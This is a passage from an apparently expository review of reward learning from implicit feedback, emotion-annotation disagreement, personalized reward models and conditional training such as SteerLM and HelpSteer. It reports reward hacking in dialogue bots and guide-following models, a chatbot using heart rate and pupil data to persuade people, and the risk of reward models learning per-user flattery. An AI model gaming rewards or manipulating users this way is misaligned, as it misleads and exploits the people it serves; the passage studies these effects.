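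Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, repeated the experiment with 46,061 exchanges. They removed profanities, one-character messages and invalid inputs so that the bots would not learn from them. Before training, they computed 30 candidate rewards for replies that users had voted on, and kept the ones that matched the votes. These included user sentiment, laughter and two new rewards for avoiding repeated words, within a reply and across a conversation. They dropped conversation length because it did not match the votes. Votes that are too rare to train on can therefore still be useful for checking a reward.

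This time 80 crowd workers talked to each bot for at least six turns and gave 600 ratings. The starting model was slightly smaller than in 2019, so the totals below are comparable only within a column.

| Training | Total in 2019 | Total in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.59 ± 1.76 | 16.03 ± 1.93 |
| User's sentiment | 15.40 ± 1.49 | 14.40 ± 2.25 |
| Bot's questions | 14.71 ± 1.63 | 14.05 ± 2.14 |
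| Users' votes | 13.00 ± 1.65 | 14.53 ± 1.96 |
| User's laughter | 12.98 ± 1.60 | 14.28 ± 1.96 |
| Avoiding repetition | not tested | 15.48 ± 1.97 |

The advantage of sentiment over votes disappeared. The paper still reports that rewarding user sentiment produced the highest-quality bot, but this is true only on the question about quality, where sentiment led the next reward by 0.02 points with a margin of error of about half a point. The reward for avoiding repetition, which depends only on the bot's own words, had the best total.

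No trained bot matched the starting model's total rating. The bots trained with a KL penalty and all the rewards combined scored 12.18 and 11.30. Yet people wrote more positive messages to these bots, and laughed more, than they did with the starting model. This is a mild case of reward hacking, because the measured reward rose while the ratings fell.

Diversity fell most, from 4.05 for the starting model to 2.65 and 2.30 for the two combined-reward bots. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the bots had too little data and settled on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in the log. The KL penalty gives only limited protection against this because it compares each word with what the starting model might have written at that point. A bot can therefore repeat a friendly sentence until it becomes tiresome and incur little penalty, as long as the sentence is fairly likely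 each time.

### Larger tests of the same idea

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, had far more data, 3.1 million messages that Meta's BlenderBot had sent to the public. They trained classifiers to predict how a user would respond to a message. For each turn, they sampled 20 replies from BlenderBot and kept the one with the highest predicted score (best-of-N selection).

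Crowd workers preferred replies selected to draw a joyful answer of at least five words over ordinary BlenderBot replies, with wins exceeding losses by 9.5 percentage points. Selecting for any answer brought no improvement and raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%, perhaps because provocation gets people to reply. Selecting for a joyful answer cut that share to 8.5%, so the mood of the next message was a safer target than continued engagement. The method may also have helped, because choosing among 20 ordinary replies is less likely than retraining on a small log to produce a bot that repeats itself.

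Results with newer assistants are less clear. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to learn from the content of users' follow-up messages, such as requests for clarification, as well as from whether the messages were positive or negative. This helped on short questions but not on longer and more complex ones. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two general weaknesses of such data. Users who don't react positively did not necessarily dislike the reply, and those who do react are not a random sample.

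### Faces, eyes and brain activity

People can type "haha" without laughing, so some researchers have turned to reactions that are harder to control. In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) used recordings of 1,656 video conversations between people. A classifier examined the listener's face, and each remark scored 1 if the expression was positive and 0 otherwise. A reward model learned to predict these scores from the text alone, so that it could later score a chatbot without a camera. The team also trained the reward model to make its scores for all the remarks in a conversation add up to the rating that participants gave afterwards. The team then used the reward model to train Llama-2, an open model from Meta, with PPO.

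*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) compares this method with simpler ones and a new one. Crowd workers read replies from several models and picked the one they would want to talk to again. They picked Llama-2 without further training in 16.3% of cases, a version trained on facial expressions alone in 9.3%, and one trained on the sentiment of the remarks in 11.3%. They picked a version trained on both facial expressions and the final rating in 23.3%.

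In the new method, a language model reads the transcript and divides the final rating among the remarks. The method reached 20.0% from the words alone and 21.3% with descriptions of the listener's face, gaze and voice, so those cues added little beyond the rating and transcript. Facial expressions did better on emotional-support conversations, where the face-only version beat untrained Llama-2 on a feeling of connection by 29% to 17%. The margins of error for that comparison are wide, and the researchers trained each version only once.

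In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues recorded where 59 consenting crowd workers looked and moved the mouse while reading chatbots' answers. A model given only the text predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 55% of the time, little better than chance. Adding gaze and mouse data raised this to 64%. The team then trained eight small language models with DPO on the predicted preferences, and a larger model scored their answers from 1 to 10.

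Training on preferences predicted from text alone raised the scores by 0.12 points, and training on predictions that used mouse data raised them by 0.35. Predictions that used gaze data without mouse data raised them by 0.11, no better than text alone, and predictions that used both raised them by 0.19. Mouse data probably helps because people have to scroll through long answers, which shows how far they read. Using gaze and mouse data together predicted preferences most accurately but did not produce the best models. Raychev and colleagues similarly found that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. Training on the workers' own stated preferences raised the scores by only 0.11, though with a slightly different training loss.

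Work on brain activity is at an earlier stage. Most of it uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through scalp sensors. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports that a simulated or physical robot arm can learn faster with EEG error signals in its reward, but researchers working with generative models have only read the signals, not trained on them. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) predicted with 81% accuracy whether ten people were satisfied with a generated image. When they predicted dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and the system generated the image again. People preferred the final images to the first ones, but some of that gain may come from having more attempts.

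Conversation is harder to decode because people don't see the result at a single moment. Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, trained a classifier to detect whether two people agreed with a cursor's movements, and it was right about two-thirds of the time. When the team ran it continuously, its output fluctuated even between cursor movements, so they did not analyse its results for conversation further.

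Even a weak bodily signal may be enough to help a chatbot influence people. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against the opinions of 24 people who wore virtual-reality headsets. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, along with an instruction to adapt its tone. Before the participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Over the whole experiment, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without. The study used the signals only as input. A developer who used them as a reward would train a model on reactions that users may not notice and can hardly suppress.

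## People who label emotion: how far they agree and whose view counts

Programs that score the mood of a text are often trained on examples that people labelled. If those people misread the examples, the program learns their misreadings, and so does any policy trained on its scores. Google's GoEmotions dataset is useful for studying this problem because Google released each annotator's choices and a data-labelling company has publicly criticised the dataset's quality.

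### How Google built GoEmotions

For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) started with Reddit comments posted between 2005 and January 2019. They kept comments of 3 to 30 tokens from forums with at least 10,000 comments. They removed adult forums and offensive comments but left in mild profanity, because people use it to express negative emotions. The team then used a small model trained on 2,200 labelled examples to predict each comment's emotion, and removed some comments with the most common predicted emotions and some from the largest forums. This left 315,000 comments from 482 forums, from which they drew a random sample. The mix of emotions therefore depends partly on the model's predictions and does not show how often Reddit users express each emotion.

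The final dataset has 58,009 comments and 27 emotion categories plus neutral. In two pilot rounds, the team dropped emotions that annotators rarely chose or could not tell apart, such as boredom and calmness, and added ones that annotators kept suggesting, such as relief and remorse.

The 82 annotators were all native English speakers from India. Three of them judged each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no emotion in common. Their task was to identify the emotions the writer expressed. They could choose several, and they chose neutral if they were not sure of any. They saw only the comment, not the name of the forum or the post it answered.

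At least two annotators agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed on one for only 31%. So for 63% of the comments, the most popular label had exactly two votes.

### Measuring agreement

Simple percentages are misleading when a label is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark fear in 20 of 1,000 comments, and 8 of those comments are the same. Neither marks fear in 968 comments, so they agree on 976, or 97.6%. That sounds excellent, but two people who scattered 20 fear labels at random would agree on about 96.1%, because 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.961. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

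kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is about 0.39. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For a rare label, it is close to the share of one annotator's uses of the label that the other annotator matched, here 8 out of 20. By the same formula, the 38% agreement between annotators in the GPT-2 study gives a kappa of about 0.17, assuming that each of the four continuations was equally likely to win.

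Demszky and colleagues calculated kappa from two randomly chosen ratings of each comment, but they prefer the correlation between each annotator's choices and the average of the others' choices. They also trained a classifier on the labels and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of true labels that it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1.

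| Emotion | Kappa | Correlation | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.749 | 0.645 | 0.86 |
| Love | 0.555 | 0.446 | 0.78 |
| Amusement | 0.474 | 0.482 | 0.80 |
| Fear | 0.394 | 0.266 | 0.60 |
| Anger | 0.307 | 0.207 | 0.47 |
| Joy | 0.301 | 0.296 | 0.51 |
| Annoyance | 0.192 | 0.193 | 0.34 |
| Approval | 0.187 | 0.385 | 0.36 |
| Grief | 0.095 | 0.162 | 0.00 |

Annotators agree most when a word clearly signals the emotion, as "thanks" does for gratitude and "lol" for amusement. For grief, a second annotator confirmed only about one label in ten, and the classifier got no grief labels right. How emotions rank also depends on the measure of agreement, since fear scores well above approval on kappa but well below it on correlation.

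Neither measure can detect a mistake that all the annotators make. If they all mistook an American expression of delight for anger, they would agree perfectly. Another test by Demszky and colleagues, which found that annotators could reliably tell all 27 emotions apart, has the same limitation because it compared the 82 annotators only with one another.

### How many of the labels are wrong?

Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, took 1,000 random GoEmotions comments and asked its own annotators whether the labels were reasonably accurate. They found serious errors in 308. The company concluded that 30% of the dataset is severely mislabelled (The Next Web, July 2022). It blamed a lack of context and the original Indian annotators' unfamiliarity with American slang, politics and jokes.

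The sample is large enough, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The standard the reviewers applied is weaker, because they judged existing labels instead of labelling the comments afresh, and Surge doesn't report how many people checked each comment or how often they agreed. Surge also had a commercial reason to find fault. Its printed examples are still useful, because readers can judge them for themselves, and they show several different problems.

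Some labels are plain errors. Annotators labelled a comment calling two children "repulsive" as approval, and "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love. Their task was to identify the writer's emotion, and hardly anyone who knows the language well would defend these answers. Several other labels, such as annoyance for "hell yeah my brother", suggest that some annotators took any swear word as a sign of bad temper.

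Other labels are wrong because the annotators lacked context. One comment, from a bodybuilding forum, admires the size of a man's trapezius muscles by saying that his "traps" hide the sun. Annotators labelled it neutral and angry. An American who saw only the sentence might have missed the meaning too. Showing the forum's name would probably have helped more than hiring different annotators.

A few of the supposed errors are defensible. Surge says that "Hi dying, I'm dad!" should be labelled amusement, not neutral, but someone who writes a joke is trying to amuse other people and may not be expressing amusement. "KAMALA 2020!!!!!!" could be enthusiasm or mockery, and annotators had instructions to choose neutral when in doubt.

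Having Indian and American annotators label the same comments under the same instructions would show how much the annotators' country matters, but Surge did not publish such a comparison. Demszky and colleagues cite a finding that Indian and American English speakers judge emotion similarly, but it concerns tone of voice, not Reddit slang. *CULEMO* (2025) gives some reason to expect differences. Annotators in six countries labelled each of 400 events with one of five emotions or neutral. The majority labels from Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates matched 55% of the time, while those from Germany and India matched only 29% of the time. However, the annotators worked in different languages, so the study doesn't test how well Indians read American English.

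*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide to how much a closer match between annotators and writers could help. In the study, 123 social media users in the United States labelled 729 of their own posts with the GoEmotions categories. Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer in at least two of these. Scored against the writers' own labels, the similar annotators had an average F1 of 0.32 and the others 0.28. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 averaged 0.40. Even the similar annotators therefore missed much of what the writers had reported.

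Authors are also imperfect judges of the emotion in their own posts. Some labelled a post neutral although its language was plainly emotional, and the label may reflect what they felt more than what they wrote. One introduced a pet dove with a smiley and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, which readers could not have fully inferred from the words. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found a similar gap in customer service conversations. Agreement between participants' reports of their own emotions and outside annotators' labels averaged 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa.

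This gap matters when a developer wants a model to detect distress in users, because a reader who labels a distressed user's message as calm is wrong about what the user feels. It doesn't matter when the model has to write cheerful stories, since the goal is how the stories seem to readers, whatever the writer feels.

### Disagreement that is not error

Annotators from the same country also have stable personal habits. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, compared each GoEmotions annotator's choices with those of others who had judged the same comments. Most gave about as many labels as their colleagues, but one gave almost two more per comment. Some tended to mark anger and annoyance together, while others kept them apart. This difference remained after Öhman and colleagues adjusted for how many labels each person generally used. Neither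 habit is a mistake, since annoyance is defined as "mild anger". Someone who merged one pair of emotions might separate another.

Some apparent disagreement comes from missing data. In the same study, three research assistants labelled short passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, but one labelled only 184 of the 1,677. When the researchers counted the blanks as judgements that no emotion was present, this assistant's agreement with a colleague had an F1 score of 0.08. On the 184 passages alone, it was 0.39. Part of the rise may have come from the choice of passages, because the other two assistants also agreed more on those 184.

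People can also agree that an emotion is present but disagree about its strength. In BRIGHTER, another dataset that Öhman and colleagues analysed, annotators rated each of six emotions from 0 to 3. An average of 1 for sadness could mean that nine readers all found a text slightly sad, or that three found it extremely sad and six not sad at all. A developer who uses the average to reward or penalise replies treats both cases the same.

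### What a majority vote discards

Most developers reduce several people's labels to one by majority vote. If 30% of readers would take a comment as sarcastic and three annotators judge it, the chance that at least two of them see sarcasm is about 22%. The final label therefore depends on who judged the comment, and it hides that a sizeable minority reads it the other way. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that two comments containing the same phrase can get opposite labels because different annotators judged them. A classifier has to treat the contradiction as noise, although each annotator may have been consistent. If the 30% belong to a group that is missing from the workforce, their reading never appears in the data.

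One alternative is to train the classifier to predict each label's share of the vote, so that it learns "two-thirds anger" instead of "anger". Öhman and colleagues report from their earlier work that training on majority labels can give higher scores on standard tests, but training on vote shares gives probabilities closer to the real spread of opinion.

Vote shares still lose information about which emotions were marked together. If one annotator marks both fear and anticipation, another marks only fear and a third marks neither, fear has two votes out of three and anticipation has one. Here the two emotions go together. If two annotators instead mark only fear and the third marks only anticipation, the emotions are rival readings, but the vote shares are the same and fear still wins a majority vote.

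Davani and colleagues built a classifier with a shared part, which learns from everybody's labels, and a small output layer for each annotator, which learns only from that person's labels. To label a new comment, it predicts each annotator's label and uses the majority prediction. With all 82 GoEmotions annotators, it predicted the majority label better than an ordinary classifier for two of six emotions and worse for four. Some annotators had labelled fewer than 100 comments, and some had no examples of a given emotion to learn from. With only the 53 annotators who had each labelled more than 1,000 comments, it did better for four emotions and worse for two. The two classifiers' score ranges overlapped, so accuracy is not a strong reason to use the method.

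The model that predicted people's votes was clearly better than an ordinary classifier at predicting where they would disagree. For nearly every emotion, the spread of its predicted votes tracked the real disagreement more closely than the classifier's uncertainty did. A developer could use this in a reward by giving less weight to emotional judgements on which people are likely to split. Training took 6.1 minutes per pass through the data instead of 5.2.

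Modelling each annotator individually requires many labels from each one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models the groups instead. This method classified subjective texts better than either majority voting or individual modelling. The groups are based on how annotators label, so the developer needs to know who gave which label but not anyone's age or nationality.

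### Two datasets that record who rated what

All of these methods require the developer to keep the annotators' identities. Two datasets of conversations with chatbots include these identities, along with demographic details. Both show how much a rating can depend on who gives it, though neither is specifically about emotion.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants answered questions about their background and values, described in their own words what mattered to them, and then talked to chatbots about subjects of their choice. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, where they expected people to differ. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect",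 which the program recorded as a hidden score from 1 to 100. They then continued with the model they had rated highest. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

The ranking of the models depended on who took part. One model ranked seven places lower among people in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among people in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. When Kirk and colleagues let 100 American men choose a model for everyone, the other Americans tended to rate it lower than the model a representative sample chose. Even the most popular model in the American sample was people's first choice at most 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others, compared with 25% expected by chance.

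PRISM's participants wrote their own messages, so few of them rated the same reply. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) instead had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations for harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The team removed 19 raters for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast, which left 104 ratings per conversation. In a second set, 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

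Most datasets have three to five ratings per item. If 40% of the population would call a conversation unsafe, an estimate from five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 5 points for an estimate from 104 raters. Comparisons between groups are less precise because each group has fewer raters. There were 22 Latino raters and 23 Black raters, for example, so the standard error for either group's view of one conversation is about 10 points.

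Which group of raters appears most consistent again depends on the measure. Latino raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did on a standard agreement coefficient, but white raters agreed the most when agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

### Reward models that take the person into account

An ordinary reward model gives a reply the same score for everyone. A reward model conditioned on the rater also takes information about that person as input, so r(prompt, reply) becomes r(prompt, reply, person). This information can be an identity number, demographic facts, a description or some of the person's earlier ratings. The Bradley–Terry loss stays the same.

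This can correct for an unbalanced group of annotators. Suppose older people prefer a formal reply 90% of the time and younger people prefer it 10% of the time. If 70% of the annotators are older, the formal reply wins 66% of all comparisons. If only 40% of the users are older, it should win 42%. A developer who knows the annotators' ages can predict each group's choices and weight them to match the users. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes an earlier system, Jury Learning, that does something similar with classifiers. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, and the system predicts how its members would label the text.

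Individual preferences are hard to predict. *PEBS* (2026) reports on a reward model with seven billion parameters, trained on 21,474 PRISM comparisons pooled from 1,113 people. It predicted the choices of 278 new people correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model with half a billion parameters did about three percentage points worse. Part of the remaining error must be noise, since people do not always choose consistently, and part arises because the model gives a response the same score for everyone.

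*PEBS* also fits a correction for each person's ratings, because careful annotators use the same scale differently. This problem led Ziegler and colleagues to give up numerical scores. A correction based on a few ratings may fit noise, so the method shrinks it towards the average. In the simplest version of shrinkage, someone with n ratings keeps n/(n + k) of their observed difference from the average. With k = 10, a person who scores replies 20 points too high gets a correction of 7.5 points after 6 ratings and 18 points after 90. A fixed correction makes scores comparable between people, but it can't represent a difference in taste because it cancels out when one person compares two replies.

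*P-GenRM* (2026) tries to predict taste by combining what it infers about an individual with the preferences of similar users. On tests built from PRISM and another collection of user ratings, it beat the best earlier method by modest averages of 2.77% with an eight-billion-parameter model and 1.99% with a 70-billion-parameter one.

A newer test, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), found that general reward models fall well short on users' individual preferences, although near-perfect accuracy is possible with the right information about the user. It concludes that making a model larger does not solve the problem, but size evidently helps, even though it doesn't supply that information. In one family of models, the larger version scored 66% to 75% depending on the subject, and the smaller one scored 49% to 59%.

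### The case for and against demographic data

The best argument for collecting demographic data is that developers cannot otherwise see who is missing. Outsiders could ask whether Google's annotators understood American jokes only because Google had said they all came from India. Some evidence also suggests that demographic details help with prediction. In the study by Li and colleagues, annotators who resembled the author did slightly better. *Modeling Human Perspectives* found that combinations of attributes, such as age, gender and education together, explained a substantial part of the variation in labels, while single attributes had not. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that the effects seem strongest when the text concerns the annotator's own group, as when gay annotators judge homophobic remarks.

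The argument against using demographics is that they usually explain little. In a 2023 study summarised in *Modeling Human Perspectives*, Orlikowski and colleagues gave a classifier a separate layer for each age group, gender or other category. The classifier did no better than one without these layers, or one with annotators shuffled into random groups. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, income, education, politics and location together accounted for only a limited part of the differences between annotators. When Li and colleagues gave language models the author's age, gender and race, the improvement was statistically significant but too small to change the median score.

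Positive results can also mislead. *Beyond Demographics* points out that some studies compared a model given demographics with one given only the text, but not with one given the annotator's ID. An unusual combination of age, job and country can identify a single person in a small dataset, so the model may learn that person's habits and appear to have learned something about the group.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, warns against inferring an individual's judgements from the group's average. It cites evidence that people's moral values affect what they find offensive more than their location or culture does. *PRISM-X* (2026), which tests personalised models on PRISM data, gives an example of a man described both by his demographics and by his own statement of his values. He is retired, never married and aged 55 to 64, with a vocational education, and he says he believes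 that people are stronger when they work together. Neither description covers how he would want a chatbot to reply when he is upset. Someone reading only the demographics might stereotype him as a lonely older man, whereas his statement at least gives something he cares about.

On this evidence, demographic data is more useful for deciding whom to recruit and for checking whether a model serves some groups badly than for predicting what a particular user wants. A few of the user's own ratings are probably a better basis for that prediction, but a reward model that learns what pleases each person can also learn how each one likes to be flattered.

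### Clinicians' judgement of emotional conversations

User preference is the wrong standard for some conversations. A person in a manic episode may prefer a reply that encourages the mania. In 2025 OpenAI asked clinicians to define good replies for such cases, and on 27 October it published the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*.

The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desirable and undesirable replies in each area and had outside experts review them. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal replies, rated models' replies or gave advice. OpenAI then trained the model further and released it on 3 October. It has not explained whether it used the clinicians' ratings as a reward or mainly trained the model on the replies they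 wrote.

Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 model and earlier models in difficult conversations. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates. If 40 in 100 of GPT-4o's replies about mental health were undesirable, a 39% cut would still leave about 24 in 100.

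The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. How far that exceeds chance depends on how many replies were undesirable. If half were, chance agreement is 50% and kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.42 to 0.54. If a fifth were, chance agreement is 68% and kappa is only 0.09 to 0.28. Professional training therefore does not remove disagreement about emotional replies, and a model trained on one clinician's judgement would regularly displease another.

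The announcement leads with a larger improvement, of 65% to 80% over the GPT-5 version of 15 August. The company, rather than the clinicians, estimated this from live conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports even bigger gains in tests graded by a language model. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance, so unacceptable replies fell by about 90% and 95% respectively.

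The automated gains might be so much larger than the clinicians' for several reasons. The two comparisons used different older models and different conversations. OpenAI also built the new automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score low. Finally, the company used its guides both to teach the model and to track its progress. A model can learn to satisfy a written guide more completely than it satisfies an experienced clinician, and reward hacking exploits that gap. The clinicians' smaller figures are more trustworthy, though OpenAI chose the conversations and published the results itself.

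In a later update, OpenAI added safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm or harm to others that becomes clear only over time. Users in internal tests had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, so training on their choices would not have favoured the change.

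## Training on scores and source labels attached to text

A developer who has scores for a set of replies can add them to the training text as tags instead of turning them into a reward. The model learns which kind of text goes with each tag, and users later prompt it with the tag for the kind they want. Researchers call this conditional training. It uses the ordinary loss for predicting text, so the developer needs no critic or KL penalty, and the model doesn't have to generate any text during training.

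### How the tags work

Suppose the training data contain a question from someone whose bread won't rise, along with three answers. Annotators have scored each answer from 0 to 9 for quality, toxicity and humour, and the developer puts each answer's scores between the question and that answer.

| Tag | Answer |
|---|---|
| quality:8, toxicity:0, humor:0 | The yeast is probably dead; test it in warm water. |
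| quality:7, toxicity:0, humor:8 | The yeast is dead. Hold a short funeral and buy some more. |
| quality:1, toxicity:8, humor:2 | People like you should stay out of kitchens. |

The loss is −log P(answer | question, tags). If 100 such questions drew 60 plain answers, 10 funny ones and 30 insults, a model trained without tags would learn to reply with an insult 30% of the time. A model trained with tags and given toxicity:0 should match the other 70 answers, with about 86% of its replies plain and 14% funny. Adding humor:8 should produce a funny answer almost every time. The insults stay in the training data, so the model still learns from them about language and what toxicity looks like.

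If the model learns the tags perfectly, Bayes' rule gives the result:

P(reply | prompt, tags) is proportional to P(reply | prompt) · P(tags | prompt, reply)

The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with exp(r/β) in place of the last term. The term it replaces is a probability and cannot exceed 1, which limits how far a faulty label can distort the output, whereas exp(r/β) can be arbitrarily large.

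### From source codes to good and bad tags

Keskar and colleagues applied this idea to a large language model, CTRL, in 2019. They began each document with a "control code", such as the website or Reddit forum it came from, and users steered the model by choosing a code. A code that names a source contains no judgement, so the model has to learn from the text itself that one forum is kinder than another.

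Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used judgements instead. They trained small models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. A classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and they put a "good" or "bad" marker before it depending on whether the score passed a threshold. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" marker. They ran the same experiment with personal information, such as email addresses, and with Python code that broke the language's style guide.

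They compared tagging with four other ways of using the same scores and measured general ability mainly by how closely a model's output matched GPT-3's.

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Keeps it, tagged "bad" | Least toxic; among the best trade-offs on all three tasks |
| Filtering | Removes it | Best on code style; furthest from GPT-3 on personal information and code |
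| Unlikelihood training | Makes its tokens less likely | Hardest to provoke into toxicity, easiest to provoke into leaking personal information |
| Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | Small improvements and a marked loss of ability |

The average toxicity of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training, a thirteenfold drop. The same classifier supplied the training tags and measured the toxicity, so part of the drop may reflect the classifier's errors. Filtering the training data beat tagging it on a test of whether generated code works.

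Korbak and colleagues also tried adding the tags late. On personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with tagging throughout training, 0.0018 with tagging only in the second half, and 0.0023 with tagging only in the last tenth. When another language model wrote prompts designed to provoke bad output, the fully tagged model took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a late-tagged model reached after one. The fully tagged model's score was still rising after the tenth round.

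### SteerLM

The chip company NVIDIA extended tagging to chatbots, giving each reply several scores. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used Open Assistant, a public set of conversations that volunteers had written and rated. It converted seven of the dataset's labels (quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness) to whole numbers from 0 to 9. Training had four steps.

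1. They trained an attribute-prediction model to read a prompt and a reply and write out the seven scores.
2. This model relabelled Open Assistant's 48,800 conversations and labelled 348,600 more from a dataset that had no such scores.
3. They fine-tuned a 43-billion-parameter language model to write each reply from its prompt and tags.
4. They asked the new model for replies of quality 9, scored the results with the attribute-prediction model and fine-tuned again. Each reply carried the scores it had earned, not the ones they had asked for.

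The second step replaces human labels with predictions from a model trained on all the annotators' labels, which evens out differences in how the annotators use the scale.

GPT-4 graded the models' answers to 80 prompts. SteerLM's total score was 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's, while a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with RLHF on Open Assistant data reached 94.2%. SteerLM and the RLHF model were built on different base models, so the training method alone may not explain the gap between them. SteerLM's answers were longer, averaging 1,906 characters to ChatGPT's 1,193, and GPT-4 tends to score longer answers higher. Twelve volunteers also preferred SteerLM, by a margin that implies a 59% win rate over ChatGPT, but the confidence intervals overlap and people can favour long answers too.

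A comparison within the project is more informative. Fine-tuning on Open Assistant without tags gave 79.7% of ChatGPT's score, and adding the human labels as tags raised it to 96.2%. Restricting the data to the 3,400 replies with the highest quality rating raised it to 98.1%, so keeping bad examples does not always help. Using predicted labels brought it to 102.7%. The extra conversations added 1 point, and the fourth step added half a point.

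We can learn little about emotion from these results, because Dong and colleagues set humour, creativity and toxicity to 0 for the benchmark. They tested the emotional tags separately and on a small scale. Raising the toxicity tag from 0 to 9 had a weak effect in the intended direction, increasing an independent classifier's average score from 0.063 to 0.104 on 100 prompts that people had written to provoke a chatbot.

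They tested the humour setting with two prompts. When asked for a good way to spend a day, the model listed activities at low settings, added a reminder to brush your teeth at 6, and answered "By spending it with you, of course!" at 9. When asked for a joke, it told one at 9, but at 6 or below it falsely replied that it didn't know any. A humour tag evidently changes more than tone, because the model learns everything that tends to accompany a low humour score, including refusals.

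### HelpSteer

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), dropped the humour label, which had a correlation of −0.10 with quality in Open Assistant. SteerLM's answers were sometimes wrong, incoherent or too long, and none of its labels addressed these problems directly. For *HelpSteer*, about 200 annotators in the United States rated 37,120 replies from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored each reply on its own, so the work grew in proportion to the number of replies, rather than with its square as it would if they had compared every pair.

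The team then trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on tagged Open Assistant conversations. The resulting model scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of two-part questions graded by GPT-4. A version trained with RLHF scored 7.21 and took five times as much computation, while training with DPO gave a score of at most 6.98. Volunteers preferred the tagged model to the RLHF one in 62.9% of comparisons.

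However, the rivals had not been trained on HelpSteer's ratings. When Wang and colleagues removed the HelpSteer tags and kept only Open Assistant's, their model scored 6.90, slightly below the 6.98 that DPO achieved with Open Assistant. Much of the advantage may therefore come from better labels rather than from tagging. Removing just the correctness tag lowered the score to 6.92 and raised the school grade level of the answers' writing.

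### What HelpSteer2 changed

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) cut the dataset to 21,362 replies for *HelpSteer2* and put more work into rating each one. At least three annotators, from a pool of about 1,000, rated every reply, and they saw both replies to a prompt one after the other. The team measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.71 after the team clarified the instructions and removed unreliable annotators, and it reached 0.79 in the final data.

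Part of this rise follows automatically from the filtering. Where five people had rated a reply, the team kept the three ratings that agreed most, then dropped prompts on which the remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. These steps removed about half the annotations, both careless ratings and ones that reflected honest differences of taste.

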